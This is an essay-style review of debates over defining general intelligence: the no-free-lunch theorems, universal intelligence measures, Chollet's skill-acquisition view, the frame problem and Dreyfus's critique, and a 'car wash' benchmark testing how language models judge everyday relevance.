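Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through larger cases. In one, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 128 possible prediction methods and eight possible histories. Every method is right all three times in exactly one history and wrong all three times in exactly one other.

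Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the equal weights are not neutral, because using them assumes that the next door is a coin toss however many doors the visitor has already tried. Wolpert defended the weights by arguing that for every weighting that favours one method, another favours its rival, so the methods are still equal on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average treats all the weightings equally, which needs as much justification as the original assumption. Wolpert did not claim that all methods work equally well in practice. According to his later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world.

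A weaker result holds without any assumption about weights. Every method that goes directly from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another such method does well. If the other two doors are unlocked, for example, "the same again" is wrong about both and "the opposite" is right about both. Every learner therefore needs some assumptions about the world. A single learner could still be good at a great many things if the problems it meets have enough in common for one set of assumptions to suit them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a general preference for simple explanations is enough for good performance on all problems that have structure.

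Goldfeder and colleagues conclude more from the theorem than it supports. They use it to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, then restate it as the claim that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. This is a different argument, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who has learned to count does not have to learn again to buy apples or keep score. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. How much performance a system loses by being broad therefore has to be measured for each set of tasks. The loss may be small for many ordinary tasks, given the positive correlations behind the g factor.

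### A score for every possible world

If success depends on how one weights the possibilities, one response is to choose the weights openly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places among the closest to a consensus. Their formula is

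Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. The agent, π, is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Σ adds up the agent's expected total rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

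Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should favour simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but the correct answer on intelligence tests is 10.

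Deep Blue, which could only play chess, gets a very low score on this measure because chess has little weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it could learn simple regularities in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. The formula also sets no limit on how long the agent may think. Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, by contrast, includes adapting with "insufficient knowledge and resources", which is closer to LeCun's complaint about finite brains.

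The choice of reference machine matters a great deal. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but because K is in the exponent, a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagine an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with no reward at all. The rules for choosing weights allow this environment to have 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the action that leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, however cleverly it behaves afterwards.

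Using similar constructions, they prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top of the ranking under some choice of weights. They also show that AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed to achieve the highest possible score, can score as close as one likes to the minimum if its assumptions come from a different reference machine than the test's. Experience may not correct this, because an agent that expects disaster whenever it departs from its routine never departs from it, and so never discovers its mistake.

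One reply is that these reference machines are unnatural. Legg and Joel Veness, who estimated the measure by running agents in randomly chosen programs, accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that bad machines exist, but report that the first simple machine they tried gave sensible results, as did minor variations on it. Leike and Hutter also call their own examples unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Researchers could insist on a machine that is easy to translate into some standard one, but they would then have to choose the standard. The formula can therefore give a sensible ranking, with doing nothing near the bottom, only after someone has decided which worlds are normal.

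### Learning quickly instead of doing everything

François Chollet, whose work led to the ARC benchmark, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can become highly skilled at a task without being able to cope with anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it has practised. If two people who have never played cards learn the same game, and one plays decently after five hands while the other needs five hundred, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition, even if both end up equally good.

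LeCun has since expressed a similar view. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion can be reduced to it. For example, an old judge who learns slowly but decides wisely would do poorly on Chollet's measure.

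It is also hard to decide how to count what a mind starts with and what it learns. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, while a newborn child starts with whatever hundreds of millions of years of evolution have built into the brain. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Chollet proposes comparing AI with people and giving both a similar set of starting assumptions. He also says that intelligence is always tied to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this limited sense of "general" a contradiction in terms.

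Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is close to Chollet's proposal but drops the word "general" and the human yardstick. An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and they expect the best systems to be specialists or collections of specialists.

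They argue for the change by testing whether popular definitions of AGI set an achievable goal, are consistent, and let researchers assess progress. Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", fails because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard, fails because such an adult is not truly general.

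The last of these objections is mostly about the word "general". A machine that matched an educated adult in every area would be just as remarkable if everyone called it "broad" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a word matters when it names a whole field's goal, and that a goal modelled on people leaves out useful things people cannot do. But an SAI that could learn to beat people at anything they do would itself be extremely broad and, given time to learn, would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

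Measuring learning speed doesn't avoid the choice of tasks either. A system may learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly, so its overall speed depends on how much weight each gets. Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks outside the human range to have "utility", because otherwise there would be infinitely many useless ones to learn. They leave utility undefined and say that the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument. But without a definition, nobody can tell which of those tasks an SAI has to learn.

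### Who chooses the tasks?

The same problem arises for any claim that one system is more general than another. Suppose system A scores 90 at drafting contracts and 30 at calming a frightened child, while system B scores 60 at both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If contracts count for 70%, A wins 72 to 60, and if calming the child counts for 70%, B wins 60 to 48.

The weights stop mattering if one system is at least as good as the other at everything on the list. That may well happen with a limited list, such as the tasks of a particular office. Leike and Hutter prove that it cannot happen when the list includes every computable environment. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does. A claim of generality therefore always depends on a choice of tasks, and usually on a choice of weights.

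Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that these choices are value judgments which researchers present as technical ones. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, because defining any of these requires deciding which abilities or conditions are desirable. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one that ignores this. It gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest descriptions, though it looks impartial because nobody picked the environments by hand. A hospital ward takes much longer to describe than a game of noughts and crosses. If the ward's description were only 1,000 bits longer, the game would count for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, a priority that hardly anyone would choose on purpose.

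Defining AGI by economic value involves a different judgment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By that standard, curing a disease would bring a system no closer to AGI if OpenAI gave the treatment away.

They also describe a problem they call "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts in software that engineers have to fix later. Researchers rely on a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. This is easy to do because "generality" has so many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the ability to learn any task, success with data it has not seen before, and the variety of goals it can pursue. The undefined "utility" in SAI is a good example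 of generality debt, although Goldfeder and colleagues at least admit that it still has to be defined.

A defender of AGI could accept all this and offer a better definition, with the tasks and weights stated openly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a definition. They would still oppose AGI as the main goal of research, because they want the field to pursue many specific goals and think the term encourages hype however carefully it is defined. These are reasons against organising a field around AGI, but they do not show that a careful definition would be incoherent. A person could agree with all of them and still think that AGI had already arrived.

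### Phlogiston or word processor

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence does not exist. In a post from October 2025, which 4gravitons reproduces, she compares it with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. Scientists gave up both when they found better explanations. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urges them to give up the idea of general intelligence too. She wants people to ask which capabilities they and the planet need but do not already have, rather than when AGI will arrive.

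The comparison with phlogiston fits when "general intelligence" means a hidden cause that explains why someone does well at many things, because such a cause could turn out not to exist. Thomson's overlapping processes and the mutualist theory are candidates to replace it. But chemists had oxygen, which explained burning better and passed repeated tests, and psychologists have not yet agreed on an equivalent. Vallor is therefore predicting a result that the evidence does not yet establish.

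The comparison with phlogiston fails when AGI describes what a machine can do. Chemists who rejected phlogiston kept using the word "flammable", because some things do burn easily, whatever the explanation. The blog 4gravitons defends AGI in this way. Word processing is also a loose set of tasks with no single scientific ability behind it, but people know what a word processor is, and word processors transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly mean a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that employers stop paying people to do them.

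This is a good answer to the charge that AGI is meaningless, and it shows that a vague concept can be useful, though how useful depends on what people do with it. A government planning for widespread unemployment may not need to know exactly where AGI begins, since a machine that does 85% of office tasks may have much the same effects as one that does 90%. But a contract that changes who owns a technology on the day AGI arrives needs a precise definition.

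Vagueness also causes trouble when people infer one ability from another. Defenders of the concept quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argue that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, and that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current AI systems have supplied. The comparison with people is of limited help. We know from long experience of people that a stranger who writes a clear letter can almost certainly read a bus timetable, but we have much less experience of machines, whose abilities may come in different combinations. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about others. 4gravitons also concedes that one cannot simply extend the idea of general intelligence to any future machine. Someone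 who learns that a program is a word processor can expect it to save a letter, but would still have to check whether it can number footnotes.

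## Why do critics say that judging relevance cannot be reduced to rules?

Critics who describe intelligence as situated judgment need to show that picking out what matters differs from the tasks a programmer can specify. Their best-known argument grew out of a technical puzzle that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the frame problem in 1969, when they were trying to make machines reason about the world by logical deduction. A program needs a description of what each action changes and also of everything the action leaves unchanged.

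### The window and the soup

Imagine a robot host whose program contains two rules:

- After the robot closes a window, that window is closed.
- After the robot carries a dish to a place, the dish is in that place.

The window is open and the soup is in the kitchen. The robot closes the window and then carries the soup to the table. Anyone watching would conclude that the window is closed and the soup is on the table, but the program can deduce only where the soup is, because nothing in its rules implies that the window stays closed while the robot carries the soup.

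The programmer can add that carrying a dish does not change any window, and that closing a window does not move any dish. Logicians call such statements frame axioms. Most actions do not change most properties, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements, most of them too obvious to mention.

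It would be better to have a single rule of thumb that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems in which a program can draw a conclusion provisionally and withdraw it later. The early ones gave odd results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A logic that assumes as few changes as possible allows two stories. In one, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each story has one change after the loading, so assuming the fewest changes does not favor the sensible one.

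Raymond Reiter found a neater method that uses one formula for each property. For example, a window is closed after an action if the action closed it, or if it was already closed and the action did not open it. Otherwise it is open. This method takes 1,000 formulas instead of 100,000. Several such solutions exist, and Murray Shanahan, who worked on one of them, describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

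Reiter's formula works only if the programmer has listed every action that can open a window. That is possible in a small world, where someone specifies all the options and rules in advance, but much harder in a real kitchen, where a draught or a cat might also push the window open.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces a wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 has stored in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

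The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

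Dennett's imagined robot R2D1 fails because labelling an implication as irrelevant takes time, just as thinking about it would. Dennett points out that a creature that needed a million years to solve a problem would not be intelligent. People manage much better. Someone who makes a turkey sandwich at midnight relies on the fact that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise. They don't think about these facts, but they would stop at once if they learned that the turkey was poisoned.

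In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) complains that the philosophers' versions are "merely superficially related" to the original problem. He has a point, since Dennett's robot R2D1 could have a perfect set of frame axioms and still be blown up. Dennett knows that he is borrowing the term, but he thinks the broader difficulty is a real discovery about intelligence and that AI deserves the credit for it.

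The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went as deep as rationality itself, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Botany seems to have nothing to do with astronomy, for example, but tree rings preserve traces of ancient bursts of radiation from the sun. If nobody can say in advance which beliefs a new fact affects, a careful thinker would have to check them all. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". (Erik Larson has since based an argument against machine intelligence on a related kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation.)

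Fodor's question is how a system could work out what to look up, and search engines don't answer it. They can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone has already decided to search for bananas and mandolins.

Fodor also raised what Ludwig and Schneider (2008) call the "Globality Problem". Some properties of a belief that matter to thinking depend on what else the person believes or intends. News that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A program that examined only the sentence about the wind could not tell whether it complicated the plan. It could if it also examined the plan, so this problem too is one of knowing what to examine.

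Even the rule that most things stay the same depends on a prior choice of which properties to count. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an astronomical number of things. Nobody would put fridgeons in a program, but the programmer has to make that choice, because logic gives no reason to exclude them.

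### Dreyfus's regress

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been criticising AI since the 1960s, and his main argument is about situations. It has seven steps:

1. A fact matters, or means one thing rather than another, only within a situation.
2. A program must therefore recognise the situation before it can tell which facts matter.
3. It can recognise the situation only from further facts, which it must pick out as relevant.
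4. Whether those facts are relevant depends on a wider situation, which the program must also recognise.
5. If the program does all this by explicit rules, it needs another rule at each step, and the steps never end.
6. People do recognise situations, usually at once.
7. People therefore do not do it by explicit rules alone.

Dreyfus illustrates the problem with a program that interprets a picture, in a passage Wheeler (2008) quotes at length in *Cognition in Context*. To interpret two dots as eyes, the program must already have interpreted the picture as showing a face. To find the face, it must distinguish the hair and outline from the shadows, which it can do only in a setting where it expects faces, such as a family scene. But to recognise a family scene, it must already have treated the people as important and the clouds as unimportant.

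Step 5 is the weakest. A computer does not need a rule for applying every rule, because its circuits carry out the lowest-level instructions directly. A programmer can therefore stop the regress by choosing some features that the program responds to in every situation. Dreyfus answers that such a program will be rigid. Fixed features are good enough in chess, where the programmer knows everything that could be relevant, but they will eventually be the wrong ones in a world that keeps producing new situations. This answer is plausible, but it shows a practical difficulty rather than a logical impossibility, and how serious the difficulty is depends on how many features the program has and how well the programmer chose them.

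Another reply is that people overlook relevant things too, so a machine needs only good rules of thumb for what to ignore. Wheeler answers that if these rules depend on the context, the program has to work out when to use them, which is the original problem. If they do not, the program will ignore the right things only by luck.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, read Dreyfus's critique as a diagnosis of why AI research kept stalling. Researchers had early successes with simple problems, promised much more and then got stuck, and Dreyfus's explanation was that people handle the harder problems in some other way. He did not present the argument as a proof that machines cannot be intelligent. As Martin and Williams point out, he accepted in 1965 that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit.

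### What people have instead of rules

Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in 1927 that people mostly deal with things as useful for some purpose rather than as objects with properties. A driver with a punctured tyre sees something that has spoiled the journey, rather than a lump of rubber of a certain mass. Each use is also connected to many others. Wheeler's example is his computer, which he uses in his office to write a paper as part of being an academic. The computer also plays games, which connects it to negotiations with his son about playing them, to being a good parent and to football training on Saturdays. A program that tried to list all these connections might never finish, and even if it did, it would still have to work out which of them applied.

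Dreyfus thought people rely on background understanding rather than on such a list. He treated this understanding as a bodily skill, a readiness "to deal with what normally shows up in that sort of situation". He and his brother Stuart, who studied how people acquire skills, argued that beginners follow explicit rules and perform badly, while experts see what to do. For example, a beginner at chess learns not to give up a queen for a pawn, but an expert knows when to do it anyway.

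Dennett points out that people are aware of very little of what their brains do, so an expert who does not notice any rules may still be following some. This weakens the evidence from how skill feels, but not the regress argument, which does not depend on that evidence. A more serious weakness in the critics' case is that "background understanding" is mostly a name for the ability that needs explaining. Dreyfus says that familiarity with the world lets people step back and work out what is relevant, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he does not explain how.

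Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, came to a similar view. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a celebrated program that followed typed English instructions about coloured blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that this approach could not be extended to ordinary language. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true and might help someone worried about moisture, but it is useless to someone who is thirsty.

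A programmer could define "water" as water to drink, but the program would then give the wrong answer to someone worried about moisture. Winograd and Flores held that every interpretation relies on assumptions that nobody can state in full, because any statement of them needs interpreting too. A programmer who turns a situation into a list of facts has already interpreted it, and the program has no way to detect when a different interpretation is needed. This objection is strong against SHRDLU, whose world contained only what Winograd had put in it, but weaker against a program that learns from millions of people who used the word "water" for different purposes.

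### Within a context and between contexts

Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a physical system can act fluently within a context, as a dinner host does when keeping the glasses full. The inter-context problem is how the system can move to a new context when the number of possible contexts is unlimited. For example, if a guest starts to choke, the host forgets about the wine, and a telephone that was irrelevant a moment ago becomes the most important thing in the room.

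Wheeler thinks that special-purpose mechanisms can deal with the intra-context problem. A female cricket, for example, finds a mate by turning towards the ear that responds more strongly to the male's song. Her ears and nerves respond mainly to that kind of song, so she does not have to sort it from irrelevant sounds. But adding more such mechanisms does not solve the inter-context problem, because something would have to choose between them. Wheeler suggests a system whose parts continuously change one another's effects, so that the whole can reorganise itself without a central chooser. Such a system might work, but this description does not explain why it would settle on the relevant context. Continuous interaction is not enough, since the parts of the weather also interact continuously and nothing is relevant to the weather.

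Some AI researchers had meanwhile taken Dreyfus's side. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal model. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objected that these robots responded only to fixed features of their environment, so they avoided the frame problem rather than solving it. He also thought that Wheeler, in another attempt at a "Heideggerian AI", still relied too much on internal representations.

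Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described brain activity as settling into one of several stable patterns. Experience changes these patterns, so the brain's response to a smell depends on what the smell has meant to the animal before, and the brain needs no stored description of the smell's importance. By 2007, Dreyfus was asking for much more than an end to explicit rules. He did not expect anyone to build a human version of Freeman's model soon, because he thought it would need a body much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and culture.

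### Networks without relevance rules

Neural networks already worked without explicit rules about relevance. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace "two opposed visions" of the computer to the early 1950s. One was to build a mind from symbols and rules, and the other was to imitate the brain with networks that learn. The regress argument was aimed at the symbolic approach.

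Current language models show how a system can weigh relevance without such rules. In a transformer, the type of network that most of them use, an operation called attention compares the word the network is processing with every earlier word in the input. It gives each earlier word a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*), summed over all the words *j*.

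Suppose the network has reached "cold" in a story about a dinner party, and that among the earlier words "window" scores 4, "guest" 1 and "soup" 0. If these were the only words, their weights would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so "window" would have the most influence on how the network represents "cold". Nobody wrote a rule that windows matter to remarks about the cold. The scores depend on values that training adjusted to improve the network's predictions. The network makes many such comparisons in parallel and repeats them over many layers, so "cold", "guest" and "window" can each affect how it represents later words.

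Step 3 of Dreyfus's argument is false of such a network, because the network does not have to pick out the relevant facts before it can recognise the situation. It also avoids R2D1's problem, since giving "soup" a low weight takes no more work than giving it a high one. The network does compare everything in its input, making about half a million comparisons for 1,000 words each time it performs the operation, but computers do this arithmetic very quickly. What it learned in training is spread over its adjustable values, and it does not search through them one fact at a time. Dreyfus's argument concerns rules about things like windows and guests, so it does not apply to the network's rules of arithmetic, just as it does not apply to the laws of physics that brain cells follow.

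Dreyfus saw that networks avoid the regress, but by 1992 he mainly doubted whether they would generalise as people do. He told a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network seemed to work until someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the rest on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise the weather instead. Any set of examples fits many rules, as the no-free-lunch results also imply, so what a network learns depends on what its design and training lead it to treat as similar. Dreyfus concluded that a network would have to share a good deal of human structure and human concerns to generalise as people do.

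This is a limitation objection, since it implies that networks without human bodies and concerns will keep learning the wrong thing. But Dreyfus underestimated the possibility that a network could pick up many human concerns from what people write.

### Escape, inheritance or concealment

Heylighen (2026) thinks in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have "side-stepped" the frame problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model avoids this comparison by choosing one word at a time.

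This removes the explosion of possibilities, but so would picking words at random, so it doesn't explain why the next word is usually a sensible one. Heylighen argues that people's values filter what they notice and write about, and that a model learns this filter by learning to predict their text. On this account, models inherit a solution that evolution and culture had already found. He adds that animals need such filters to stay alive, whereas a language model has no values of its own and gets its goals from users.

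Martin and Williams reach a similar conclusion from the chess program Deep Blue. Dreyfus had doubted that a machine could master chess by searching every possibility, finding a mathematical shortcut or following experts' stated rules of thumb. Deep Blue also had 700,000 grandmaster games to draw on. If a position had occurred in one of them, the program favored moves that strong players had often chosen and won with, and it sometimes played such a move without searching. The grandmasters could not have fully explained their choices, but the program could use them without an explanation. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT as a descendant of this method. They call the combination of person and machine an "extended-mind cyborg" because people write the texts the machine learns from and the prompts it answers.

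This is the best available explanation of how a machine could get around Dreyfus's argument while his account of human expertise remains true. But the comparison with Deep Blue is limited. Deep Blue's store of games was useless once a position was new, which happens early in most chess games, whereas people constantly ask language models things nobody has asked before. Inheritance explains where a model's sense of relevance comes from, but not why it should carry over to situations that no text describes. People also leave out what they think is obvious, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, so a model has to infer these facts from how people write about everything else.

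In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that fluent text only hides the problem. They accept that attention in language models imitates Heidegger's web of connected meanings, since each word gets its significance from its relations to others. But they call the imitation "flat" because words are connected only to other words, not to a life in which time passes and things matter. A model may write a smooth essay on how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They concede that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to later training and fact-checking, which they say mask the flaw without removing it, so errors will reappear elsewhere.

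If every corrected error counts as masking, no improvement could count against their view. They do propose tests, which helps, but they also need to specify which errors will persist and in what kind of system. Part of their explanation is also wrong. They argue that a model can never decline to answer because it always has to produce another word, but developers can train a model to write "I don't know".

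*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* reserves "context" for the world people live in and uses "co-text" for the numerical relations between pieces of text that a language model computes. This distinction is a useful correction to engineers' talk of a model's "context", but it does not show how much of the context a model can recover from the co-text. For example, a written description of the dinner party may mention the open window and the guest's glance, in which case the relations between the words carry information about the room.

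Heidegger's readers disagree about what this means for understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding* uses his later writings on language to treat language models as a distinct alternative to earlier neural networks. *Haugeland's understanding* adopts the stricter view of the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that understanding something requires caring about it and taking responsibility for getting it right. He called this being capable of "giving a damn". This objection concerns whether anything matters to the system, so a model that always picked out the relevant fact might still understand nothing.

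Having an ability is also different from being able to explain it. Wheeler defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to context, and he counts people among those systems. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a popular theory of the brain whose proponents claimed it had solved the problem, and concludes that no theory in cognitive science, including this one, has done so. If that is right, nobody can yet explain how people judge relevance, although they plainly do. So even though nobody can explain how a language model would judge relevance, that is not a reason to think it can't.

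## How well do current AI systems judge what matters in everyday situations?

Researchers can test whether a machine picks out what matters without first explaining how anyone does it. The best-known test began in February 2026 as a joke question on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a user called Kévin tried the question on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

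The question is a small example of the relevance problem. The only number in it is the distance, which usually matters to someone deciding whether to walk but has no bearing on the answer here. The answer depends on a requirement that the question leaves out. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that AI sceptics took the chatbots' mistake as confirmation that AI was not so intelligent after all.

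### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 chose walking and 11 chose driving on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten times. Only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 chose driving seven times, and 33 models never chose it.

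Most of the wrong answers praised walking as quick, cheap and good for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". Some right answers rested on equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro argued that walking pollutes more than driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

For comparison, the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better and 46 did worse. More than a quarter of the people were wrong, so the answer is less obvious than the jokes about chatbots suggested. Some of them probably clicked without reading, but random clicks would be right half the time, so they could explain all the errors only if 57% of the people had clicked at random.

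A more charitable explanation is that nobody who wanted to wash a car would normally ask this, so a listener might assume the car is already at the car wash. Jo tested something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres. The model never recommended driving in 20 attempts when given only the question. When Jo added that the user was at home with her car parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 attempts. An assumption about where the car was cannot explain the other 14.

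### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the hidden requirement affects the answer. They used seven models whose adjustable values are public, which let them read off the probabilities of the two answers directly. Their score is

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive).

A positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. The score was calculated for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the choice should depend on distance.

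In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, along much the same S-shaped curve as the score for the coffee shop (the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.97). If the requirement controlled the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, but the requirement only moved the curve down. In Qwen3-32B, for example, the odds in favour of walking 10 metres were roughly 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The model began to favour driving to the coffee shop at 5 kilometres and to the car wash at 2 kilometres.

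GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving in every wording of the car wash question. But it only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, which used a different format, it chose driving only once in ten tries.

In these models, the need to have the car there works like one more consideration to add to the distance. This is wrong because, while a sunny day might make a long walk worthwhile, walking to the car wash without the car is pointless at any distance. Adding considerations up can still give the right answer when the shift is large enough. In another sweep, a cheaper shop did not offer the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the right shop at every price, though their curves still followed the price.

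The method is limited because it reads the answer immediately, before a model can write out any reasoning. Li and colleagues also did not run the sweep on people. Over a quarter of Rapidata's respondents chose walking at 50 metres, but presumably almost nobody would at 100 kilometres, so the average human answer would depend on the distance too.

### Removing the requirement

A model might choose driving because the errand requires the car, or because it tends to choose driving for any errand. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. Each has two versions, which differ by a small edit that removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. For example, one scenario involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the edit changes "couch" to "lamp".

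Five people judged each version. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the right choice in both versions, and if it passed several other checks. They then gave the scenarios to ten models, seven times each, and calculated what they call selectivity:

*S* = *p*(careful choice when the requirement applies) − *p*(careful choice when it does not).

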